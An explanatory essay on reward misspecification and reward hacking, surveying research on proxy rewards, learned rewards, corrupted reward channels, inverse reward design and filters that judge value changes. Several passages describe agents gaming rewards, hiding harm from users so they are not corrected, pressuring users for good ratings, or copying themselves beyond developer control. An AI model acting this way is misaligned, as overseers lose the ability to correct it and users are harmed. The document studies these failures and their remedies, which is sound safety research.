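Suppose some further signal, like nausea, adds −3 at each harmful step. The planner needs to walk the corridor only once, and it can do so without choosing R. The Q-learner has to keep choosing R, and at a learning rate of 0.5 its estimate of R's value, which starts at 10, doesn't fall below S's value of 1 until the ninth try. A world model lets an agent correct the error with much less experience, but only once a signal reflects the harm. For people, that signal can come from someone else. The smokers who chose less tobacco after seeing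 health warnings did not have to fall ill first, because others had already linked smoking to illnesses that come decades later.

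## The view that a better world model serves a wrong reward more effectively

Even a perfect world model does not stop a planner from choosing R when the reward leaves out the harm, and several AI safety researchers think the same holds for planners in general. A planner ranks futures by their reward, so learning more about the world makes its predictions more accurate but does not change the ranking rule. If the reward is wrong, a better model helps the planner find futures that score well and are bad for people.

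Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of planning agents, gives an everyday example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Someone sees Ahmed in a queue and learns that people who wait there get ice cream after a few minutes, but will join the queue only if they already want some. Knowledge of other people's feelings works the same way, since a hunter can understand what an animal wants and use that to kill it. Most people also want to fit in with those around them, but Byrnes counts that wish as part of the human reward, so a machine would lack it unless its designers built it in.

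### The reward function and the learned value function

Byrnes had set out a fuller version of the argument in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The agent he describes has three parts that learn: a world model, a planner that proposes plans, and a value function that evaluates them. A fourth part, the reward function, is written by programmers and scores what happens, and those scores train the value function. Byrnes expects researchers to build agents like this because DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero already resembles one, and because he thinks the human brain does too.

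In this design, the agent's goals can go wrong in two places. The reward function may differ from what the designers want, a specification error that Byrnes calls the outer alignment problem. The value function may also differ from the total reward it is supposed to predict, an estimation error that he calls the inner alignment problem.

Experience usually reduces estimation errors, but Byrnes doubts that it will do so reliably here. The reward function scores whatever its programmers connected it to, such as a button, a camera or a list of correct answers. The value function scores concepts in the world model, and as that model grows, it includes more concepts that the reward function has never scored. For example, a person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, although no reward has ever depended on it.

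Byrnes gives several ways for the two to come apart:

- Past rewards can fit more than one goal. If an agent loses points whenever someone catches it lying, it may learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. The two differ only when it can lie undetected.
- The agent can credit the wrong cause. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, but she was coming down with the flu.
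- One set of rewards can produce conflicting desires. Byrnes likes candy and also likes being healthy. When he isn't hungry, the second desire can win for good, because he can throw the candy out.
- A better world model can change what a goal refers to. An agent might learn to do what its programmer wants while it still thinks of the programmer as having one consistent set of wishes. Once it learns that people want contradictory things, it is unclear what the agent will do.

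In the last of these cases, learning more about the world creates the error. In an ordinary learner, the reward would correct the value function after the agent had carried out a bad plan. Byrnes is concerned about plans for which this correction would come too late, such as the agent copying itself to computers its developers don't control or rewriting its own reward function.

Byrnes's argument is about future systems, and most of his examples of the inner problem come from people. Still, it shows that a better world model could cause two kinds of trouble. If the value function tracks the reward closely, the agent pursues the wrong reward more effectively. If it doesn't, the agent may pursue something else that is hard to predict. Byrnes doubts that separating the two problems helps much in solving them, since an agent's behaviour depends on both.

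### When two rewards can never disagree harmfully

A wrong reward would do no damage if it never favoured a worse policy over a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. They compare the true reward with a *proxy*, the reward that the learner trains on in its place. Write J₁(π) for the total true reward that a policy π can expect, and J₂(π) for its total proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there is some pair of policies π and π′ for which

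J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable, and any change of policy that raises the proxy leaves the true reward the same or higher.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another set. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), even though the true rewards are 1 and 2.

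These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or does not. If policies can be random, almost no proxies are safe. Suppose the fork has a third option, T, and the true totals are 1 for S, 0 for T and −5 for R. A proxy that gives S a total of 1 and the other two 0 never ranks a worse option above a better one. But a policy that tosses a coin between S and R averages a proxy total of 0.5 and a true total of −2, so the proxy ranks it above T even though it is worse.

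Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, then either they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum. Each term is the number of times the policy takes an action in a state, with later steps discounted, multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If both totals vary and do not increase in exactly the same direction as the counts change, some small change to the policy raises one total and lowers the other.

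The theorem applies to any set of policies in which the learner can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. This includes the set of policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward and the set of policies that are nearly deterministic.

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues stated that if at least two of the policies have different counts, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same total. Gradually changing the true reward into its opposite produces such a proxy. At some point, two policies that had different totals become equal before any pair has swapped places, and the reward at that point is the proxy.

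*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a condition missing from the theorem: the policies' counts, treated as points in space, must not all lie on one line. If they do, all the differences between policies reach zero at the same moment, and the reward at that moment gives every policy the same total. Any two points lie on a line, so the original fork, with only the policies "always R" and "always S", is an exception to the theorem as first stated. A proxy there can only rank R and S correctly, rank them in the wrong order, or fail to distinguish them. The correction is small, because most sets of three or more policies meet the condition. The same paper proves a parallel to the first theorem for errors in the world model.

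These theorems are weaker evidence for the pessimistic view than they may appear. In the example with T, a learner that maximised the proxy would always choose S, which is also best under the true reward. The proxy is hackable because it and the true reward rank two other policies differently, but the learner would have no reason to settle on either of them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking.

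Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of hacking closer to what people worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as the one already in use, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward in the situations that this policy encounters. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The fork with uncounted harm meets this definition. Under a reference policy that always takes S, the reward signal and the true reward are identical at every step. The policy that maximises the signal takes R, and the total true reward falls from 1 to −5.

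### A small reward for a means

A designer who knows how to reach a goal may reward steps towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an environment with three states to show how badly this can turn out. The agent starts in a common state, where the true reward is 0. At each step where it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the means, where the reward is −1. From there it can either stay or move to the end, which has a large reward M. After the end, it returns to the common state.

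If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end, so a cycle averages 102 steps. Each cycle earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, from staying at the means forever.

If the reward at the means is changed from −1 to 1, moving on earns 21 per cycle, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues derive the threshold above which a reward at the means makes the agent stay there. For these numbers it is 0.2 / 1.01 ≈ 0.198, about 1% of the reward at the end.

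In this example, a more accurate world model lowers the planner's true reward, even though the reward signal stays the same. Suppose the planner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for ε, the probability of leaving the common state, when the true value is 0.01. It predicts a cycle of four steps and a reward of 21 / 4 = 5.25 per step, so it keeps moving and, because of this error, earns the best possible true reward. As it gathers experience, its estimate falls towards 0.01. Once the estimate drops below 1/19, the predicted cycle is longer than 21 steps and staying at the means has the higher predicted reward, so the planner stays there and its true reward falls to −1 per step.

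Designers do not have to make this mistake by hand, because a common way of learning rewards from people makes it for them. In this method, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and choose the one they prefer. A program then looks for the reward function that best explains their choices. It assumes that the probability of choosing clip A over clip B is

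σ(rewards in A − rewards in B),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. But people also care about where a clip leaves things. Someone who prefers the clip in which a robot walks towards a treasure may do so only because the robot will soon reach it. Marklund and colleagues therefore model the choice as

σ(rewards in A + V(last state of A) − rewards in B − V(last state of B)),

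where V is the value of a state.

If both clips start in the same state and last one step, the rewards in this second formula cancel, leaving only the difference in value. The program has no term for value, so it counts that difference as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The last column of this table shows the learned reward for the three states above, with the constant chosen so that the common state gets 0.

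| | True reward | Means set to 1 | Learned from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |
| End | 20 | 20 | 19.8 |
| Average per step, always moving on | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average per step, staying at the means | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |

The means has a value of 18.6 because an agent there is about to gain 19 points in two steps, 18.6 more than it would gain in two average steps. The learned reward gives the agent this value every time it is at the means, whether or not it goes on to the end. More data would not correct this error. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value, and the example shows that even a small share of value can be enough to cause the error.

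In a similar case from 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns its reward from transcripts of good therapy. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure. But a cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could score more by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

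The severe result depends on an environment where the agent can rarely return to the most rewarding states and can easily remain in states that are useful only as a route to them. Marklund and colleagues prove it only for their three-state example but expect it to apply more widely. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a possible remedy, a method that fits the second formula instead of the first and so learns a reward function and a value function separately from the same choices. This method corrects the reward by improving the model of how people choose, which a better model of the environment would not have done.

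### Experiments with more capable learners

By 2022, researchers had collected many anecdotes about reward hacking but had done few systematic experiments. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran some of the first in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road network. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones. Their main test was to enlarge the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

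Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine faulty rewards they earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden because the agent switched to a different strategy at a certain network size.

The clearest case is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The true reward favoured a short average journey time, while the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones kept it parked on the ramp. Parking the car can raise the average speed. If 20 cars are driving at 25 metres per second and merging would leave all 21 at 22, the average is 22 with the car merged and 20 × 25 / 21 ≈ 23.8 with it parked. But the parked car never finishes its journey, so the true reward suffers.

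In the COVID simulation, the agent decided each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep the city's restrictions. The proxy reward counted health and the economy but left out political damage. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it caused the political damage that the proxy left out.

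Pan and colleagues varied capability in other ways. Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. Longer training on one *Riverraid* proxy first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, even though larger networks had not lowered the true reward with that proxy. In the COVID simulation, testing more of the population for infection gave the agent better information. The proxy reward stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

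This last experiment comes closest to testing whether knowing more about the world makes a wrong reward more harmful, and its effect was small. All the agents were model-free, so the study is evidence about capability in general and supports the claim about world models only by analogy. In several cases, more capability did no harm. When *Riverraid* agents got points for surviving while shooting as little as possible, the larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored higher in the actual game. More capability did harm when it let the agent use a strategy that scored well on the wrong reward but badly on the true one, such as parking on the ramp. A planner with a better model would probably find more of these strategies, but it would also find more good ones.

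The sudden drops make a faulty reward harder to notice in time. Before a drop, the proxy and the true reward can rise together, and in most of the pairs studied the two were strongly correlated. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect the larger ones to behave differently.

### Whether user feedback can keep correcting the reward

All of these arguments treat the reward as fixed, but the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose to keep changing it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 book chapter that Byrnes quotes at length, they predict that AI will learn mainly from its own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results, costs or heart rates. A separate neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might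 depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would also use the user's reports of how satisfied they were to adjust the reward and correct any misalignment.

Silver explained the safety argument in a podcast with the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He argued that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, it would notice people's distress when it began making too many paperclips and would switch to a different combination of measurements. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

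The proposal would work well in the simplest case of the fork. The user's complaint adds the missing harm to the reward, as nausea does in a rat, and a planner with a good model then switches to S at its next visit. Van Roy makes the related argument that learning about the reward should be continual, because in complex environments nobody can collect enough data in advance to rule out a severely wrong reward.

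Byrnes replies that an agent can influence its feedback just as it can influence anything else in its world. If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward is based on the user's reports of satisfaction, the agent can raise its score by pressuring the user to report being satisfied.

The fork shows why a fuller world model could make this worse. Suppose the agent will visit the fork ten times and can hide the harm from the user by giving up 1 point per visit. If it takes R openly, it earns 10 points, the user complains, the reward changes, and it takes S on the other nine visits, for a total of 10 + 9 = 19. If it takes R and hides the harm every time, it earns 10 × 9 = 90. A planner whose model includes the user's complaint therefore hides the harm. A planner whose model leaves out the user has no reason to hide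 it, so it takes R openly and the user corrects it after the first visit. By the true reward, the planner with the fuller model ends with −50, before subtracting the points lost by hiding, while the other ends with −5 + 9 = 4. This result requires an agent that plans across visits and can deceive the user.

Developers already correct rewards by training an agent, seeing what it does, changing the reward if they don't like the result, and training again. Byrnes agrees that this works well today and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough to anticipate being corrected and work around it. Such an agent could behave well until its developers could no longer change it.

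Silver and Sutton could answer that Byrnes has misread their design. They describe two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal that determines how the lower level combines its measurements. Byrnes addresses this version too, by imagining a system that sets weights on 100 different measurements. He calls the possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that every one of them would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible, so a clever method for choosing among them would not help.

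His claim that every setting is dangerous is the weakest step in the reply. He supports it with examples and a challenge to readers to propose a reward that he cannot find a way to game. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues would make almost every setting hackable, but a hackable reward can still have a good best policy, as in the example with T. Feedback also has some formal support. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues and proves that the best policy for its repaired rewards earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. Such a repair would rule out R if the reference were "always S", but not if it were "always R". A guarantee like this also requires feedback that reflects the true reward, which people cannot give if the agent hides the harm.

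Silver and Sutton are therefore right that a specification error need not be permanent, and that a planner can respond quickly to a corrected reward. The disagreement is over whether people will still be able to correct the reward when the agent can predict the correction. No experiment discussed here tests this, because Pan and colleagues' agents could not influence the people who wrote their rewards.

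### Why people give up pleasures that harm them

Human behaviour seems to contradict the claim that learning facts does not change the ranking rule. Many people stop smoking after learning what it does to the lungs, although each cigarette is as pleasant as before. Perhaps learning about a harm can also change what a planner chooses.

In many of these cases, the person already disliked the harm. Smokers had experienced pain and breathlessness, or feared death, so they did not need a new goal to want to avoid cancer once they learned that smoking causes it. This is late harm, which a better world model helps to correct.

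People also give things up because of harm to others. Someone might stop eating meat after learning how farms treat animals, at no benefit to their own health. Byrnes would attribute this to social drives in the human reward function, which make the suffering of other people, and perhaps of animals, unpleasant to think about. He points to sociopaths, who can understand what others feel without caring. He says that psychologists who tried to teach them empathy mostly made them better at faking it. This suggests that knowing about a harm isn't enough without some motive to avoid it. But the broader claim that such a motive always comes from the reward is hard to test, because whenever people give something up, one can suppose that some part of their reward function favoured doing so. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the social part works.

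His own example of addictive drugs is a bigger problem for the simple version of the argument. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, even though they expect it to feel very good. Their reward function would score the drug highly, but they act on their value function, which scores it low. Some people go further and change their future rewards. A person with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects.

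An agent that judges plans by a learned value function can therefore act against its reward because of something it has learned. For example, if an agent had learned on other tasks to avoid hurting people, and then found out from its world model what happens after R, it might refuse R even though the reward signal for R is 10. The claim that facts never change the ranking is strictly true only for a planner that ranks futures by predicted reward.

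Byrnes does not find this reassuring. A person who avoids the drug sees that as good, but a programmer who wrote that person's reward function would see an agent that had departed from its reward and was interfering with it. An agent that had learned a harmful goal could protect that goal in the same way. Whether departing from the reward helps depends on what the agent has come to value, and the mechanism does not favour the true reward.

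Such a departure may not last, either. People who never try the drug never receive the reward that would raise its value for them, but a learner in training usually has to try every action now and then. When the agent at the fork first took R, it would receive 10 points, and the training algorithm would raise the agent's estimate of R's value. If this happened often enough, the agent could lose its reluctance to hurt people, even though its world model still correctly predicted the harm.

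## The view that a learner can be built to question its reward

Training can undo an agent's learned refusal of R, because ordinary reinforcement learning treats every reward as correct. Researchers have proposed two kinds of learner that would not treat rewards this way. One treats the reward as evidence about what its designer wants, so it can doubt the reward. The other uses its current values to judge each change to them, and rejects changes that look bad.

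### Inferring what the designer wants

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it. A robot that later comes across lava may drive straight into it. A reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on every map Alice tried, so leaving the penalty out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

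Their method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. It describes each path by a list of features φ, such as the number of steps on each type of ground, and the reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features. If w* stands for the true weights and w̃ for the weights the designer wrote down, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w* · φ̃).

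Here φ̃ is the average list of features for a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment, so w* · φ̃ is the true reward that this robot would earn there. The number β sets how good the learner assumes the designer to be at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w* · φ̃) / Z(w*).

P(w*) is the prior, the probability the learner gave w* before it saw the designer's reward. Z(w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without it, a w* that gave every path a high reward would look likely whatever the designer had chosen. The learner also has to predict how a robot would behave under each of those rewards, which requires a world model of the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists the set of possible rewards and the robot's response to each among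 the method's known inputs.

Suppose a designer tests a learner only in harmless corridors and sets no penalty for the kind of step that follows R. The learner starts with −3, 0 and +3 as equally likely true weights for such a step. All three lead to the same behaviour in the tests, so they remain equally likely afterwards. At the fork, these weights make R worth −5, 10 or 25, respectively.

The average of these is 10, so a learner that maximised the average would still take R. In general, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning for the average over many rewards is the same as planning with one average reward, so the uncertainty makes no difference. Their agent instead draws a sample of weights and chooses the path with the best worst case. The worst case is −5 for R and 1 for S, so the agent takes S.

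"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in a grid world called Lavaland, where the training map had no lava and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the type of ground. The cautious agent still mostly avoided the lava, because rewards that penalised those unfamiliar readings were as likely as the one the designer wrote. The cautious agent and one that took the reward literally both did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. The cautious agent went to a target that both sensors recognised.

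This caution also applies to good surprises. If the steps after R were really worth +3 each, the agent would pass up 25 points to get 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions.

The method also does little about a harm that the designer overlooked in a familiar setting. Suppose that the tests included the fork itself, and that the designer could have written a weight of either 0 or −3 for the harmful steps. The first sends the robot to R and the second to S. If the true weight is −3, those choices earn −5 and 1, so with β = 1 the probability of the designer writing 0 is

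e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e¹) ≈ 0.0025.

If the true weight is 0, the probability is almost 1. A learner that initially considered weights of 0 and −3 equally likely now assigns −3 a probability of about 0.25%, because it treats the missing penalty as deliberate. If it assumed the designer was less reliable, with β = 0.1, it would assign −3 a probability of 33%. The uncounted harm on the fork may well be an oversight of this kind, since nobody measures the losses of the people it affects, either in testing or in use.

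### Corrupt rewards

The problem has no solution without some assumption about how the reward went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment in which each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but an unknown corruption function may change the reward the agent observes. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

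For every such environment there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function hides the change. The agent observes the same things in both, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so it can't do well in both. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with someone who knows the true rewards. Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, if the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one.

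Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can end up with almost the worst possible average true reward even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true one. This holds even when the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt, can reach every state and can stay in any of them. The agent explores and settles on the state that seems best, but it cannot check whether that state's reward is real. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence from elsewhere that the state inflates its own reward.

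The agent can learn the true reward if it can also get information about a state while in other states. If at most q states could be corrupt, it is enough for the agent to observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the observations can be wrong, so the majority is right. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, or receive a careful evaluation back in the laboratory.

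An agent without such information can limit its losses by choosing at random among states with high observed rewards. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06. This strategy works when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, which isn't the case on a fork with two branches.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

A more recent approach tries to identify the unreliable rewards by how much disagreement there is about them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* trains several value estimates from different starting points and also collects reward ratings from several annotators. With the weights used in its experiments, the learner scores an action by

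J = μ / (1 + λ × (σ_m + σ_h) / 2),

where μ is the average value estimate, σ_m the standard deviation of the estimates, σ_h the standard deviation of the ratings, and λ the strength of the discount.

Suppose all the value estimates for R are 10 and three people rate R at 10, 10 and −5. The standard deviation of their ratings is 8.66. With λ = 5, the largest value tested, R scores 0.44 and loses to S, which scores 1 if nobody disagrees about it. With λ = 2, R scores 1.04 and narrowly wins. When an estimate is negative, though, disagreement raises the score. An action with an estimate of −10 and the same disagreement would score −0.44 at λ = 5, ahead of one that everybody agrees is worth −1.

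On a small grid with a goal worth 10 and a trap that gave a misleading reward of 4, an ordinary Q-learner visited the trap about 16 times per episode late in training, while the new learner hardly visited it. A version that measured the uncertainty but didn't use it to discount the score still made about 13.5 visits, so most of the benefit came from the discount. The new learner's average true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the Q-learner, so it avoided the trap but still didn't do the task very well.

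The method assumes that a reward can be badly wrong only where it is highly uncertain. The experiments built in this assumption by using three simple programs as annotators, which rated traps differently. One gave ratings near the true cost, another gave traps a steady, fairly attractive rating, and the third rated traps at random. On the fork with uncounted harm, the value estimates would all settle at 10. If the annotators all missed the harm too, there would be no disagreement and therefore no discount, and the learner would take R.

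### A wrong prior or a wrong model of people

A learner that infers the true reward can only consider the possibilities its designers gave it. If its prior assigns zero probability to a reward weight of −3, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the learner observes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method cannot be expected to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. They also assume designers make random errors, but real designers may make systematic ones.

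A low prior is much less serious than a prior of zero. Suppose the learner that gave −3 a probability of 0.25% now maximises the average and hears complaints from people in R's corridor. If p is the probability of −3, R is worth 10 − 15p on average and S is worth 1, so the learner takes R until p passes 60%. If it correctly believes that a complaint is nine times as likely when the harm is real, p rises to about 17% after two complaints and 64% after three, when the learner switches to S. But if it believes that people complain equally often whether or not the harm is real, a thousand complaints will leave p at 0.25%.

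The learner can't correct that belief by itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that nobody observes the true reward, so the learner has no data showing how people's behaviour depends on it. The designer has to supply that part of the model. If that part is wrong, the learner may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

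The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives an example of how a mistake about reward can last forever. An agent that can be in either of two states watches a person's actions to learn which state the person prefers, but a faulty sensor in the second state makes it misread those actions. Everything it sees could mean either that the person prefers the second state or that the sensor is faulty. If it considers a fault less likely, it concludes that the person prefers the second state and stays there, even though the person prefers the first.

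How accurate does the model of people need to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. When actions are continuous, they prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The proof, however, uses a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. The optimistic result assumes that preferences respond smoothly to reward. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under that condition,

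expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the error in the model is a standard measure of the distance between predicted and actual behaviour. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, including with data from real people. An approximately correct model of people therefore seems to be enough in ordinary cases. The learner that ignores complaints has a large error, which this bound does little to limit.

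### Judging the future by the present reward function

The second kind of learner doesn't try to infer the true reward. Researchers first developed the idea for agents that can change their own reward function, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it. Such an agent may earn more by changing the program than by doing its task. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that it should evaluate imagined futures with the reward function it has now. If Θ_t is the reward function in force at step t, an ordinary agent planning at step k maximises

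Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

the sum of future rewards as the agent will receive them. Schmidhuber's agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k),

which scores every future state S_t by the present function Θ_k. Rewriting the program then gains it nothing. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues calls this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function.

The design suits model-based learners because they have both things it needs, predictions of future states and a reward function that can score those states without the agent visiting them. A Q-learner's stored values may mix rewards from before and after a change in the reward function, and the Q-learner can't separate them. All the algorithms that Everitt and colleagues write out for this design take a predictive model as an input, although they suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave like one version of the design.

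The two versions differ in whether the agent anticipates that changing its reward function will change its later choices. Everitt and colleagues compare them in a grid world with rocks and diamonds. The agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects this, and the agent can also alter its reward by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects both. An agent that anticipates the change in its choices avoids the user and the tiles, and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores that change doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds.

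The same difference determines whether the agent hides R's harm from its user when it visits the fork ten times and loses 1 point each time it hides the harm. If it plans for the correction, it hides the harm. If it plans as if it will always follow its present reward function, it expects 100 points from taking R openly and only 90 from hiding the harm. It therefore takes R openly, and the user corrects it after the first visit, even if its world model predicted the user's complaint perfectly.

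This partly answers Byrnes's argument that a capable planner will work around its own correction. Developers would have to train an agent that actually plans this way, and if hiding the harm had no downside, the agent would have no reason to prefer either course. An agent that doesn't resist correction also won't protect its reward function from accidents, so Everitt and colleagues recommend choosing between the versions according to whether correction or protection matters more. Neither version solves the problem of writing a good reward function, as they also stress, so an agent of either type takes R until someone corrects it.

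### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by current values into a practical algorithm that adds a filter to a standard model-free learner. The learner first trains on data without reward hacking, and learns from them its values and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action in each state. The algorithm then checks new experience as follows.

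1. The learner takes an action and observes the reward and the next state. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the learner stores the experience as usual.
2. If the reward is a surprise, the algorithm makes two copies of the learner and gives them equal amounts of further training, between 500 and 7,500 updates in the grid worlds. One copy trains on the old experience alone, and the other trains on the new experience as well. The copies are forecasts of how the learner would behave without and with the new experience.
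3. An evaluator scores both copies. It runs each one for n steps in a model of the environment, adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts, and adds the learner's stored value for the last step. The evaluator is frozen, meaning that it uses the learner's reward model and values from before the copies were trained.
4. If the copy with the new experience scores at least as high as the other, the learner stores the experience. Otherwise it discards it and starts a new episode.

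The long forecasts were necessary because the filter did not work reliably when Opryshko and colleagues compared the learner before and after a single update. A learner's behaviour changes only once it assigns the hack a higher value, and by then an evaluator built from the learner's values also rates the hack higher.

The filter's guarantee depends on the evaluator's accuracy. If the evaluator scores each copy within ε of its true return, then at worst it overrates one copy by ε and underrates the other by ε, so it cannot reverse a true difference of more than 2ε. The filter therefore rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. This guarantee covers only one decision at a time, so small losses can still add up over many accepted experiences.

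If the model of the environment is exact, the evaluator's error is at most

ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q,

where ε_R is the largest error in the reward model and ε_Q the largest error in the stored values. With the usual grid-world settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this comes to about 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. The reward model matters much more, because its errors can accumulate over 30 steps.

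Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with ten runs of each. Four were grid worlds:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a button at the bottom gives a misleading +5, and pressing it repeatedly moves the box down.
- In Absent Supervisor, a short cut carries a penalty that the reward signal includes only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomatoes, but a bucket makes them all look watered.
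- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10.

The other three were simulated robots with misleading bonuses. A robot arm received 50 points for staying in one small region for 15 steps. A four-legged robot got a bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving fast, and a running robot got one for keeping its front end low at high speed.

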